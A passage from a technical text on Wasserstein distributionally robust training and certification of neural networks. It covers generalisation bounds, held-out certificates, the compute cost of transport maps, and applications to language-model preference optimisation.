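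Step 5 can save a lot of computing time, because many images do not affect the certified limit. In the four-input example under $W_2$, the error lies between 36% and 50%. Raising the certified radius of the safest input from 1 to 2 would change nothing, because the budget runs out before reaching that input. If a better verifier raised the radius of 0.2 to 0.3, the certified limit would fall to 36% and the gap would close. A stronger attack could also close the gap by finding an error at 0.2 instead of 0.3. We can't tell which will happen from the width of the gap alone.

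Trying different attacks gives some indication of whether the attack is weak or the certificate is loose. A modest change to the attack lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 20 points, so it's reasonable to expect further drops and to distrust the attack figure. A loose certificate becomes the more likely explanation when several very different attacks stop at about the same accuracy. If the network is small enough, a complete verifier could settle the question for individual images.

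A pointwise attack can replace a distributional one when none is available, since the accuracy that remains under it is also a valid upper limit on accuracy under $W_2$. This limit is often loose, and for the ResNet-18 it would be 55.54%, more than twice the accuracy that remained under the two-stage attack.

Whether the gap matters depends on the accuracy an application needs. If the certified error limit is 50% and an attack has already produced 36% error, worst-case accuracy on this test set is between 50% and 64%. A requirement of 45% is therefore met, and one of 70% is out of reach. A requirement of 60% may or may not be met, so it is safest to treat it as unmet until a better certificate is available.

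## Extending a certificate from the sample to new data

A certificate can hold for every point in a sample and still be useless for new data. For example, a network could give the right label within a distance of 0.5 of every CIFAR-10 training image and answer "cat" everywhere else. A pointwise adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ could not cause any errors on the training set. But practically no new photograph lies that close to a training image, so the network would label nearly all new images "cat" and misclassify those that show anything else.

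The worst-case loss in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the $n$ sample points is $V_n(\varepsilon)$, and the same quantity around the population $P$ is $V_P(\varepsilon)$. The certificates so far bound $V_n(\varepsilon)$. Some of the results below use $V_n(\varepsilon)$ to bound only $V_P(0)$, the ordinary loss on new data. A robustness guarantee for new data needs a bound on $V_P(\varepsilon)$, which is harder to get.

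### Making the ball contain the true distribution

The most direct remedy is a larger ball. If the sample lies within $\eta$ of $P$, every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ lies within $\varepsilon+\eta$ of the sample, by the triangle inequality. Hence

$$V_P(\varepsilon) \le V_n(\varepsilon+\eta)$$

This holds for every network, including one trained on the same sample. The difficulty is the size of $\eta$. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounded the expected distance between a sample and its source. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates the bound for $W_1$, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for data with one component, $n^{-1/2}\log n$ with two, and $n^{-1/m}$ with $m\ge3$, provided that very large values are rare enough. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected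 Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) later gave explicit bounds for finite sample sizes.

A CIFAR-10 image has $m=3072$ components and the training set has 50,000 images, so the factor is

$$50{,}000^{-1/3072} \approx 0.996$$

The whole training set therefore shrinks the bound by 0.4% compared with a single image. Halving the bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images, a factor with 925 digits. The distance is also large, because all the probability in $P$ has to travel at least as far as the nearest sample point. Comparing volumes shows that if the pixel values were independent and uniformly random, practically every new image would be at an $\ell_2$ distance of more than 13 from all 50,000 sample images, compared with the usual budget of 0.5.

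Because their pixels are far from random, photographs probably lie close to a set of much lower dimension. Even if only that lower dimension counted, the factor would still shrink slowly as images are added. With an effective dimension of 30, it is 0.70 for 50,000 images, and halving it takes a billion times as many images.

Bai and colleagues (2023) applied the rate to neural networks. If the training set and the test set both lie within $\varepsilon$ of $P$, they lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so robustness on the training set at radius $2\varepsilon$ limits how far accuracy can fall on the test set. Their bound on the probability that a sample is further than $\varepsilon$ from $P$ is $K\exp(-Kn\varepsilon^m)$. For CIFAR-10 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, $n\varepsilon^m$ is about $10^{-920}$, so the bound is almost exactly $K$ for any realistic $K$. $K$ must be at least 1 for the bound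 to hold at tiny $\varepsilon$, so the bound gives no guarantee here. Their distance is also infinite if any labels have to change, so a sample whose class proportions differ even slightly from those of $P$ is infinitely far from $P$, and one would have to apply the rate to each class separately.

The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that the slow rate is essentially the best possible, so a better proof would not fix this approach. But the tutorial also notes that the ball doesn't have to contain $P$, only some distribution on which the loss is at least as high as on $P$.

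### How much smaller the ball can be

Suppose, for example, that the data have 3,072 independent standard Gaussian components and the "loss" is the linear score $w^\top x$ with $\|w\|_2=1$. Its true average is 0. Its average over $n=10{,}000$ sample points is $w^\top\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the sample mean, and taking the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ adds exactly $\varepsilon$ to that. The robust loss is therefore a valid upper bound on the true average loss whenever $\varepsilon\ge -w^\top\bar x$.

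For a fixed $w$, $w^\top\bar x$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n=0.01$, so a radius of 0.03 is enough with 99.9% confidence. If training picks $w$ after seeing the sample, the radius must work for every $w$ at once, so it must equal the length of $\bar x$, which is about $\sqrt{3072/10{,}000}\approx0.55$. A ball that contains $P$ needs a radius of more than 70, because new points are that far from the nearest sample point.

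| What the ball has to achieve | Radius needed |
|---|---|
| Bound the loss for one $w$ chosen beforehand | 0.03 |
| Bound the loss for every $w$ | 0.55 |
| Contain the true distribution | over 70 |

The first radius does not depend on the input dimension, and the second depends on it only because a linear score has as many weights as inputs.

### Covering numbers

The dual formula makes the same saving possible for other losses. It turns the worst-case loss into an average of penalised losses $\varphi_\lambda$, and an average converges much faster than a whole distribution. Sinha and colleagues used this to prove that, with high probability,

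$$V_P(\sqrt\rho) \le \lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(x_i) + \text{error term}$$

for all network weights, all budgets and all $\lambda$ simultaneously. The cost here is squared distance. Because the bound holds for all weights, it also holds for the ones that training selects, and one can tune $\lambda$ on the same data.

The error term depends on a covering number. For a tolerance $\tau$, this is the size of the smallest list of loss functions such that the loss of every possible network stays within $\tau$ of one of them at every input. If the list is finite, we can bound the sampling error of each function on it and add up the chances that these bounds fail. For a given $\lambda$, allowing for an adversary doesn't require a longer list, because if two losses differ by at most $\tau$ everywhere, so do their penalised losses, since the same penalty is subtracted from both.

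For a network with $k$ weights in a bounded set, whose loss changes at a limited rate with the weights, the error term is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. This term no longer depends on the input dimension, but modern networks have more weights than inputs. For BRONet's 68 million parameters and 50,000 images, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 37, before multiplying by constants that depend on the loss and the size of the weight set. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 gives no information. Sinha and colleagues' reservation about security-critical use comes from this term, which their plots of the certificate omit.

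A similar result holds for the achieved budget $\hat\rho$, the average cost of the adversary's moves. When $\lambda$ is above the concavity threshold, a small change in the weights moves the adversary's destinations only slightly, so the budget measured on the training set again differs from the population budget by at most a term of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

### Turning sampling error into budget

Later work accounts for the error term in the choice of radius. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that for $p$ between 1 and 2, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ (up to logarithms) is enough for the robust loss on the sample to bound the ordinary loss on the population, up to a remainder of order $1/n$.

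The reason is the same as in the Gaussian example. For small radii under $W_2$, the ball increases the worst-case expected loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss. Sampling error is about the standard deviation of the loss divided by $\sqrt n$. For a standard Gaussian distribution in any dimension, the standard deviation of a function is at most its root-mean-square gradient, so a radius of $3/\sqrt n$ covers about three standard errors. Gao's proof needs a similar inequality for the true distribution, as well as limits on how fast the loss or its gradient can change. The theorem's radius shrinks as the sample grows, and it bounds $V_P(0)$, not $V_P(\varepsilon)$, so it covers generalisation but not an adversary who attacks the new data.

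Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the leftover and allowed for such an adversary. Let $s$ be the most by which the sample average of $\varphi_\lambda$ falls short of its population average. Then

$$\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_\lambda(x_i) \;\ge\; \lambda\Big(\rho-\frac{s}{\lambda}\Big)+\mathbb E_P[\varphi_\lambda]$$

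The right-hand side is the dual bound for the population at a slightly smaller budget. So if the best $\lambda$ for the sample is at least $\lambda_{\text{low}}$, the worst-case loss on the sample at budget $\rho$ is at least the worst-case loss on the population at budget $\rho-s/\lambda_{\text{low}}$. For example, with $s=0.02$ and $\lambda_{\text{low}}=1$, a sample certificate at $\rho=0.25$ is also a population certificate at $\rho=0.23$.

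Much of the proof shows that $\lambda$ is bounded away from zero. The best $\lambda$ is the slope of the worst-case loss as a function of the budget, so it is zero once the adversary can move all the data to where the loss is highest. The critical radius is the smallest budget at which this happens for some network, and the theorem applies only well below it.

Azizian and colleagues assume that the data lie in a bounded convex set, that the cost is squared Euclidean distance, and that the losses are twice differentiable with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives. The smoothness condition allows networks with tanh or GELU activations but excludes those with ReLU. They also assume that no loss in the class is flat across the data. For budgets near the critical radius, they need a further condition on the shape of the loss near its maxima.

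*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) drops most of these conditions. Its theorem covers ReLU networks, max-pooling and any continuous transport cost that is zero only when nothing moves. It still requires bounded data, a critical radius above zero and a loss class of limited complexity, which bounding the weights guarantees. The robust loss then bounds the ordinary population loss for all networks in the class once the budget exceeds $\alpha/\sqrt n$ and the sample is large enough.

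The main weakness is the size of the constant $\alpha$. With a loss between 0 and 1, $\lambda_{\text{low}}=1$ and 99.9% confidence, Le and Malick's formula gives about 200 even with the term for the richness of the class set to zero. For 50,000 images, the budget would then have to exceed 0.89, while the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 is a squared budget of only 0.25. The omitted term grows with the square root of the number of weights, so "dimension-free" refers only to the inputs. Le and Malick list better constants as future work, and they have estimates of $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ only for linear and logistic regression.

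A continuous cost function must also be finite, so the cost of changing a label can't be infinite. The adversary in this theorem can therefore relabel images at a finite cost, which most of the earlier certificates don't allow.

### Guarantees for the costs used in adversarial training

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, allow infinite label costs. They also cover the pointwise adversary and a softer version that moves freely within a distance $\delta$ but incurs an increasing penalty beyond it. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and some $\beta$ and is Lipschitz in the input, that the set of inputs is convex, that every permitted move has a cost below a common limit, and that the class of losses has finite covering numbers. The penalty must also meet a growth condition,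 which powers of the distance with exponent greater than 1 satisfy.

Their first theorem compares the lowest worst-case loss that any network in the class can reach on the sample with the lowest it can reach on the population. The chance that either exceeds the other by $2D_n+t$ or more is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2nt^2}{\beta^2}\Big)$$

where $D_n$ is an integral over covering numbers that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for ordinary parametric models. A second theorem concerns the network that training produces. With high probability, its worst-case loss on the population is within $4D_n+t$ of the best possible, plus whatever error the optimiser leaves.

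These bounds do not depend on the adversary's budget, which suits adversarial training, where the budget is small but stays fixed as the data grow. Birrell and Shen point out that an earlier bound for fixed budgets grows without limit as the budget shrinks, and that others do not approach zero as the sample grows. They also show that robustness adds little to the amount of data needed. With squared cost, letting $\lambda$ vary enlarges the covering number about as much as adding two weights would. Another theorem, for classification only, covers adversaries that can reweight the examples as well as move them.

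For a large network, however, the number of existing weights is the problem. With $\beta=1$, 50,000 images and 99.9% confidence, $t$ is only 0.008. But $D_n$ contains the same $\sqrt{k/n}$ as before, multiplied by 12, so it is several hundred for BRONet. The theorems explain why adversarial training should work with enough data, but they don't give a usable number for networks of this size.

### A certificate from held-out data

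All these bounds pay for the possibility that training has adapted the network to the sample. With fresh data there is nothing to pay for. Fix the weights and $\lambda$, then draw $n$ new points independently from $P$. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does the penalised loss, as Birrell and Shen note in their proof. It is never below the original loss, and it is at most 1 because the penalty is never negative. The values $\varphi_\lambda(x_i)$ are then independent numbers between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can fall below the true one:

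$$\Pr\Big[\mathbb E_P[\varphi_\lambda] - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(x_i) \ge t\Big] \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to the allowed failure probability $\alpha$ and using the easy half of the dual formula, which holds around any distribution, gives a population certificate:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\lambda(x_i)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

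At 99.9% confidence, the last term is 0.059 with 1,000 points and 0.019 with 10,000. It doesn't depend on the input dimension or the number of weights. Because the random part doesn't involve $\rho$, one sample covers every budget at once. To try 100 values of $\lambda$ and keep the best, we divide $\alpha$ by 100, which raises the term from 0.019 to 0.024 with 10,000 points.

We can apply this to the certified radii of BRONet. Let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An image with certified radius $r$ then has a penalised loss of at most $\max(0,1-\lambda r^2)$. In the previous section, rounding the radii down to 0, 0.14, 0.28 or 0.42 guaranteed an accuracy of 57.6% on the CIFAR-10 test set under $W_2$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The same number comes out of the dual formula with $\lambda=1/0.28^2\approx12.5$:

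- The 21.7% of images without a useful radius count as 1.
- The 10.9% with a radius of 0.14 count as 0.75.
- The rest count as 0, so the average is 0.299.
- Adding $\lambda\rho=0.125$ gives an error of at most 42.4%.

With rounded radii, the best $\lambda$ is always $1/r^2$ for one of the three positive values, so we only need to divide $\alpha$ by three. The sampling term is then 0.020. If the test images were a fresh sample, accuracy would be at least 55.6% on every distribution within 0.1 of the population, with 99.9% confidence. Extending the guarantee from the 10,000 test images to all images of that kind lowers the bound by only two percentage points.

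Researchers have compared designs on the CIFAR-10 test set for years, so a design that survives these comparisons has partly adapted to that test set. The same happens on a smaller scale when a developer computes the certificate, dislikes the result, retrains the network and computes the certificate again on the same points.

The sampling term also does not account for errors in the search. Suppose the true penalised losses average 0.40, but gradient ascent stops early and returns an average of 0.30. The formula then gives $\lambda\rho+0.319$, which is too low to be valid, and more data shrinks the sampling term without correcting the error. The certificate needs an upper bound on each $\varphi_\lambda(x_i)$, which can come from concavity, a Lipschitz constant or a certified radius. If the radii come from randomised smoothing, we must add their failure probability to $\alpha$.

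Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it needs a cap before Hoeffding's inequality applies. A cap of 5 multiplies the sampling term by five, to 0.093 for 10,000 points. This is another reason to certify the error rate directly.

### Central limit theorems for adversarial training

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable data possible. A central limit theorem uses the data's actual variation, so its intervals are narrower but only approximate. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) prove two such theorems for the lowest penalised worst-case error achievable by any measurable rule that assigns probabilities to the classes, not only by neural networks. This lowest error is denoted $R_n$ on a sample and $R$ on the population.

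In the first theorem,

$$\sqrt n\,\big(R_n-\mathbb E[R_n]\big) \to \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the best classifier's penalised loss over the population. It describes how much $R_n$ would vary between samples of the same size. It does not tell us how far $R_n$ is from $R$, since the centre is the average of $R_n$ itself. That average is never above $R$, because each sample gets the classifier that suits it best. In high dimensions the difference can be huge. Suppose two classes overlap so heavily that no classifier can have an error below 40%, but the sampled images all lie far apart. Some classifier then fits every sample almost perfectly, so $R_n$ is always close to zero, and the theorem's interval would be narrow and in the wrong place.

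The second theorem is centred on the population value, but it adds random noise with a smooth density, such as Gaussian noise, to both the sample and the population before comparing their values. This gives an approximate confidence interval for the lowest achievable robust error on noisy images rather than the original ones. The theorem requires data without heavy tails, a condition that images satisfy.

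Both theorems require a cost that is strictly convex and grows faster than distance, such as $(d/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. This excludes the pointwise adversary, and Kim and Kwon show why with three equally common classes located at the points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical steps, and the budget is 1. The adversary can move all three classes to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest error is 2/3. If we shift the third point left by any amount, it can no longer meet either of the others, and the lowest error drops to 1/3. Because of jumps like this, a tiny sampling error can have a large effect.

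The theorems also require the dual problem to have a unique optimal solution, because $\sigma^2$ depends on that solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, provided that the adversary leaves part of the data unmatched with the other class. For more than two classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

They also bound the gap in population performance between the classifier that is best on the sample and the one that is best on the population. With no limit on the classifiers, this bound is proportional to the $W_1$ distance between sample and population, and again shrinks at the slow rate $n^{-1/m}$. For CIFAR-10, the explicit bound multiplies $n^{-1/m}$ by more than 100,000.

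Kim and Kwon leave neural networks and losses such as cross-entropy to future work, so their theorems do not give a confidence interval for the certificate of a trained network. If the network is fixed before the data arrive, the central limit theorem gives one. In the BRONet example, the penalised losses have a standard deviation of 0.43, so the 99.9% margin for a single $\lambda$ is 0.013, compared with 0.019 from Hoeffding's inequality. The central limit theorem margin is a large-sample approximation, so a certificate should use the Hoeffding margin.

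## What transport maps cost for large models

A certificate takes one search per data point, but training repeats the search for every example in every batch, so most of the computing time goes into training.

### Counting the work

A convenient unit is the forward pass, which computes the network's output for one example. Ordinary training needs about three units per example, because computing gradients for all the weights takes about twice as long as the forward pass itself. An ascent step on the input needs only two, since it skips the gradients for the weights. With $K$ ascent steps per update, training takes longer than ordinary training by a factor of

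$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

For $K=15$, which Sinha and colleagues used, this gives a factor of 11, slightly above the five to ten they reported in 2017. For $K=20$, the factor is about 14. Memory use does not grow with $K$, because the weight update does not account for how the final point depends on the earlier steps.

Reassigning examples across a batch of $B$ requires the loss and the distance for every pair of example and candidate. The losses take only one forward pass per candidate, since the same logits give the loss for every label. The distances take about $B^2m$ multiplications for inputs with $m$ numbers. For 256 CIFAR-10 images, that is 200 million, fewer than a ResNet-18 uses to classify one image. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues list the $B^2$ comparisons among their method's main limitations, but a batch would need about 180,000 images before computing the distances took as much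 work as one forward pass over the batch.

An input-convex map adds a second network. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, this network has 2.4 million weights. Nearly all of them multiply the input directly, about 770 for each of the 3,072 pixel values, so the same design would need about 116 million weights for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Its quadratic term has rank 512, so that term can move an image in at most 512 independent directions. A full-rank term would need $m^2$ weights for an input of $m$ pixel values, which is 9 million for CIFAR-10 and 23 billion for the larger photographs.

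### Transport between two samples

These training methods don't need to find an optimal coupling between two samples, because the dual formula replaces that problem with separate searches. Estimating a Monge gap or measuring the shift between two datasets does require an optimal coupling. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) reports that standard exact methods have a proven running time of order $n^3\log n$ for $n$ points on each side.

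Sinkhorn's algorithm adds an entropy term with weight $\kappa$ and alternately rescales the rows and columns of the plan, at a cost of order $n^2$ per cycle. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) derives how many cycles it needs. The entropy term raises the optimal value by at most $2\kappa\ln n$. After $k$ cycles, the algorithm's value is below the new optimum by at most $2C^2/(\kappa k)$, where $C$ is the largest ground cost. The two errors have opposite signs, so each may be as large as the tolerance $\tau$. Choosing $\kappa=\tau/(2\ln n)$ then gives

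$$k = \frac{4C^2\ln n}{\tau^2}$$

The total work is of order $n^2C^2\ln n/\tau^2$, the same bound that *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) proves. If the goal is to compute the entropy-smoothed cost itself, $\kappa$ stays fixed and the work grows only like $1/\tau$, as *Faster Wasserstein Distance Estimation with the Sinkhorn Divergence* (2020) shows.

Whether the approximation saves time depends on the accuracy required. For 256 points and a tolerance of 1% of the largest cost, the formula gives 222,000 cycles, or about 15 billion operations, while an exact method of order $n^3$ needs about 17 million. For 60,000 points and a tolerance of 10%, Sinkhorn's bound is about one-fourteenth of $n^3$. These are worst-case counts without constant factors, and the algorithm often converges much faster. Memory is also a limit because a table of all costs between two sets of 60,000 points takes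 14 gigabytes in single precision.

| Part | Approximate work | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the input | $2K$ forward passes per example | model size, number of steps |
| Reassignment | one forward pass per example, plus $B^2m$ per round | batch size squared, input dimension |
| Input-convex map | at least $770m$ weights in the CIFAR-10 design | input dimension, rank |
| Exact transport | $n^3\log n$ | sample size |
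| Sinkhorn's algorithm | $n^2C^2\ln n/\tau^2$ | sample size, accuracy |

### Measured runtimes

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues timed their CIFAR-10 training runs with a ResNet-18 on four A100 processors:

| Training method | Inner search | Seconds | Relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 20 steps | 659 | 1.0 |
| Per-sample ascent | 20 steps | 1,320 | 2.0 |
| Ascent with reassignment | 30 steps, 4 reassignments | 3,612 | 5.5 |
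| Input-convex map | 20 steps on the map's weights | 4,037 | 6.1 |
| Sinkhorn | 20 steps, 8 particles per image | 6,241 | 9.5 |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao (gradient flow) | 32 particles per image | 6,396 | 9.7 |
| Unconstrained neural map | 20 steps on the map's weights | 11,051 | 16.8 |

The Sinkhorn method in this table doesn't run Sinkhorn's algorithm. It samples from the worst-case density that the entropy term produces.

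In the table, per-sample ascent, a distributionally robust baseline, trained in a third of the time the input-convex map took. This contradicts the claim in the text that the map trains faster than every other such baseline.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the seconds measure. They are total training times in the main text but times per epoch in an appendix. The total is more plausible, because at 659 seconds per epoch each processor would have run at less than 1% of the speed an A100 can reach on such a task. The ratios are the same either way.

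The number of steps only partly explains these ratios. Standard adversarial training and per-sample ascent take the same number of steps and use the same rule for step size, yet per-sample ascent took twice as long. The rule can try up to ten shorter steps each time, so perhaps the penalised search needed more of these trials. Reassignment should take at most 1.6 times as long as per-sample ascent, but it took 2.7 times as long. The unconstrained map should have been faster than the input-convex map, because it gives a destination in one forward pass while the input-convex map also has to compute a gradient. It was not faster, and the paper doesn't explain why. The times exclude the search for good step sizes before the final runs.

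The map's design also affects the time required. A larger input-convex map with quadratic terms in every layer had 32 million weights and took 11,325 seconds. Keeping only the last quadratic term and shrinking the hidden layers cut the time to 4,037 seconds, with no loss of accuracy under PGD.

### An estimate for a billion parameters

A transformer with a billion parameters processes its input as tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so ordinary training takes 6 billion operations per token. With $K=20$ and no line search, adversarial training takes $2\times(2\times20+3)=86$ billion. One A100 running at 40% of its top half-precision speed performs about 125 trillion operations per second.

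| Training data | Ordinary | With 20 ascent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens (fine-tuning) | 1.3 hours | 19 hours |
| 20 billion tokens (training from scratch) | 11 days | 160 days |

Even the longest of these runs would take about a day on a few hundred processors, so training a model with a billion parameters is feasible. But the factor of 14 applies at every model size, and few developers would accept it for their largest training runs. If every step used all ten trials of the line search, the factor would be about 80.

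Reassignment would add little computation. For 256 texts of 512 tokens, with 2,048 numbers per token, computing the distances takes less than 0.1% of the work of one forward pass. An input-convex map over a whole text is a bigger problem, mainly because of memory. Each text has about a million numbers, so the CIFAR-10 design would need 810 million weights, nearly as many as the model itself. The map needs little arithmetic because it uses each weight only a few times per text, while the transformer uses its weights for every token.

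### Why accurate maps are hard to find

More computing time doesn't guarantee a good map, because high dimension causes two separate problems.

One is statistical, and it arises when the map has to carry one dataset onto another, such as scans from one hospital onto scans from a second. Suppose we know the first distribution $P$ exactly and estimate the optimal map $T$ to $Q$ by $\hat T$, using $n$ samples from $Q$. Applying $\hat T$ to $P$ gives an estimate $\hat Q$ of $Q$. Moving each $\hat T(x)$ to $T(x)$ is one possible transport plan, so

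$$W_2(\hat Q, Q) \le \big(\mathbb E_P\|\hat T(x)-T(x)\|_2^2\big)^{1/2}$$

An accurate map would therefore give an equally accurate estimate of the distribution. Without smoothness assumptions, no estimate of a distribution can converge faster than about $n^{-1/m}$ in general, so no estimate of a map can either. At this rate, the whole CIFAR-10 training set was barely better than a single image. Assuming the map is smooth improves the exponent, but for a fixed degree of smoothness the exponent still shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows.

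An adversary avoids this statistical problem because it chooses its own target and, knowing the network, can evaluate the loss anywhere. It still has to find the highest of many peaks, and more data doesn't make that search easier in general. The reassignment theorem needs enormous batches because of geometry. The number of small, non-overlapping balls of radius $r$ that fit into a larger region grows exponentially with $m$, but their probabilities add up to at most 1. Some of the balls must therefore have almost no probability, whatever the data distribution. If a best destination lies in one of them, a batch rarely contains an example near it.

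Tests of neural transport solvers also show that useful maps can be inaccurate. *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (Korotin, Li and colleagues, 2021) used input-convex networks to build pairs of distributions with known optimal maps. Many solvers did not recover those maps accurately but still performed well in applications, and greater accuracy didn't always improve image generation. *Kantorovich Strikes Back!* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) ran a similar test for $W_1$. None of the solvers computed the distance accurately in high dimension, but many gave useful gradients. These results are a good reason to judge an adversarial map by the loss it reaches and to be cautious about claims that it is optimal.

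The maps on CIFAR-10 may also be simpler than their architecture allows. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues limited the quadratic term to rank 1 or 2, the hidden layers contributed only 7% to 9% as much as the quadratic term. The gradient of a quadratic function is linear, so the learned part of those maps was close to a fixed linear transformation of the image. An input-convex network can approximate any convex function in theory, but training does not necessarily use that freedom.

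### The scale reached so far

Researchers have mostly applied Wasserstein training to small image classifiers. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned only two of the smaller designs on RobustBench because of the computation required. Certification has scaled further, to the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, whose certified radii can be computed without a search.

For language models, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied a Wasserstein method to Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The worry is that people who use the model may have different preferences from those in the training data. Their Wasserstein version adds the gradient estimate described earlier to the DPO loss:

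$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\big(\mathbb E\|\nabla_z\ell(z;\theta)\|_2^2\big)^{1/2}$$

Here $z$ is a training example with a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. Training needs no ascent steps, but it has to differentiate a gradient, which by the same kind of count roughly doubles the work of an ordinary update. They also tested a version based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which only reweights examples, favoring those with a high loss. They ran only this version on the 8-billion-parameter model, citing limited computing resources.

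| Instruction-following score | DPO | Wasserstein | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The table gives each method's best setting. On mathematics, the larger model scored 0.08 with DPO, 0.06 with the Wasserstein version and 0.19 with the divergence version. In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 was trained on preferences for text expressing fear, and the evaluation was gradually shifted towards anger. Both robust versions performed much better than DPO as the evaluation shifted.

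Despite the gains, the gradient estimate does not certify robustness, and the theory covers only models whose scores are linear in fixed features. Even for these models, the proven bound on the error in the learned weights shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. A change of preference also flips a label, which is a discrete jump, so a gradient penalty is at best an indirect defence against it.

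Other work on language models also uses divergences. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) addresses failures caused by small changes in wording by putting more weight on the difficult parts of a response. This gained 4.4 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark over the same training without reweighting. Reweighting adds very little computation, but it cannot produce a wording that is missing from the data. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this limit by first attacking each example separately, moving the vectors that represent its tokens, and then reweighting the results.

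### When the input is text

Embeddings are vectors of perhaps a few thousand numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. They let us measure how far an adversary moves a sentence. But most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any token, so an attack that ends at one of them doesn't show that the model fails on any actual sentence. An upper bound over the whole space is still valid for real text, though often looser than necessary.

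The gaps between tokens also change what a small budget allows. Suppose the closest replacement for any token is at distance 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A pointwise adversary restricted to real text can't change anything, so a pointwise certificate at this radius is trivial. Under $W_2$ the adversary can replace one token in 1% of the texts, since $0.01\times1^2=0.1^2$, and under $W_1$ in 10% of them. If the smallest gap is $g$, at most $\varepsilon^2/g^2$ of the probability can move under $W_2$, so the worst-case loss rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ if the loss is bounded. The gradient estimate, which rises in proportion to $\varepsilon$, describes how the loss changes in the space between tokens, where there is no real text.

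The unit of distance is arbitrary too. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes every distance ten times as large. If training can adjust the embeddings, it can weaken the adversary by spreading them out, so a radius is meaningful only if the embeddings or their scale are fixed. Distance also doesn't reliably follow meaning, since adding the single token "not" reverses what a sentence means.

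Comparing texts position by position works poorly when a word is inserted at the start, because all the others shift. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats each text as a distribution with equal weight on each token's vector inside the model. It compares several answers to the same question by their average $W_2$ distance. This score is stable under small changes, because matching each token with its own altered version is one possible transport plan. If the token vectors of every answer move by at most 0.1 in root-mean-square distance, no distance between two answers changes by more than 0.2, though this doesn't guarantee that the answers are true.

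For short edits, one could test every replacement without using the geometry. A text of 512 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 51 million variants that differ in one token, so an exact answer for one text would take about 51 million forward passes. Allowing two replacements would take more than a quadrillion passes.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. It puts the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of tasks rather than around individual texts. The result is theoretical, and a bound on shifts between tasks doesn't limit the effect of rewording a prompt.

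### Cheaper routes

Moving features instead of inputs saves the most computation. In one experiment, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues passed each CIFAR-10 image through a frozen ResNet-50 and trained only a linear classifier on the resulting 512 features. The adversary moved these features, so its steps did not require running the large network. A hundred such steps take about a million multiplications, while one pass of a ResNet-50 over a standard photograph takes about four billion. The input-convex map did slightly better than the unconstrained one at most attack strengths and lost less accuracy on unaltered data.

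A linear classifier also makes it easy to obtain a real certificate. If its weight matrix has spectral norm $s$, the cross-entropy has $L_{xx}\le s^2/2$, so the search objective has a single peak whenever $\lambda>s^2/4$. At the experiment's $\lambda=10$, any spectral norm below 6.3 meets this condition. But the guarantee covers only changes to the features, as in the dog-breed experiment.

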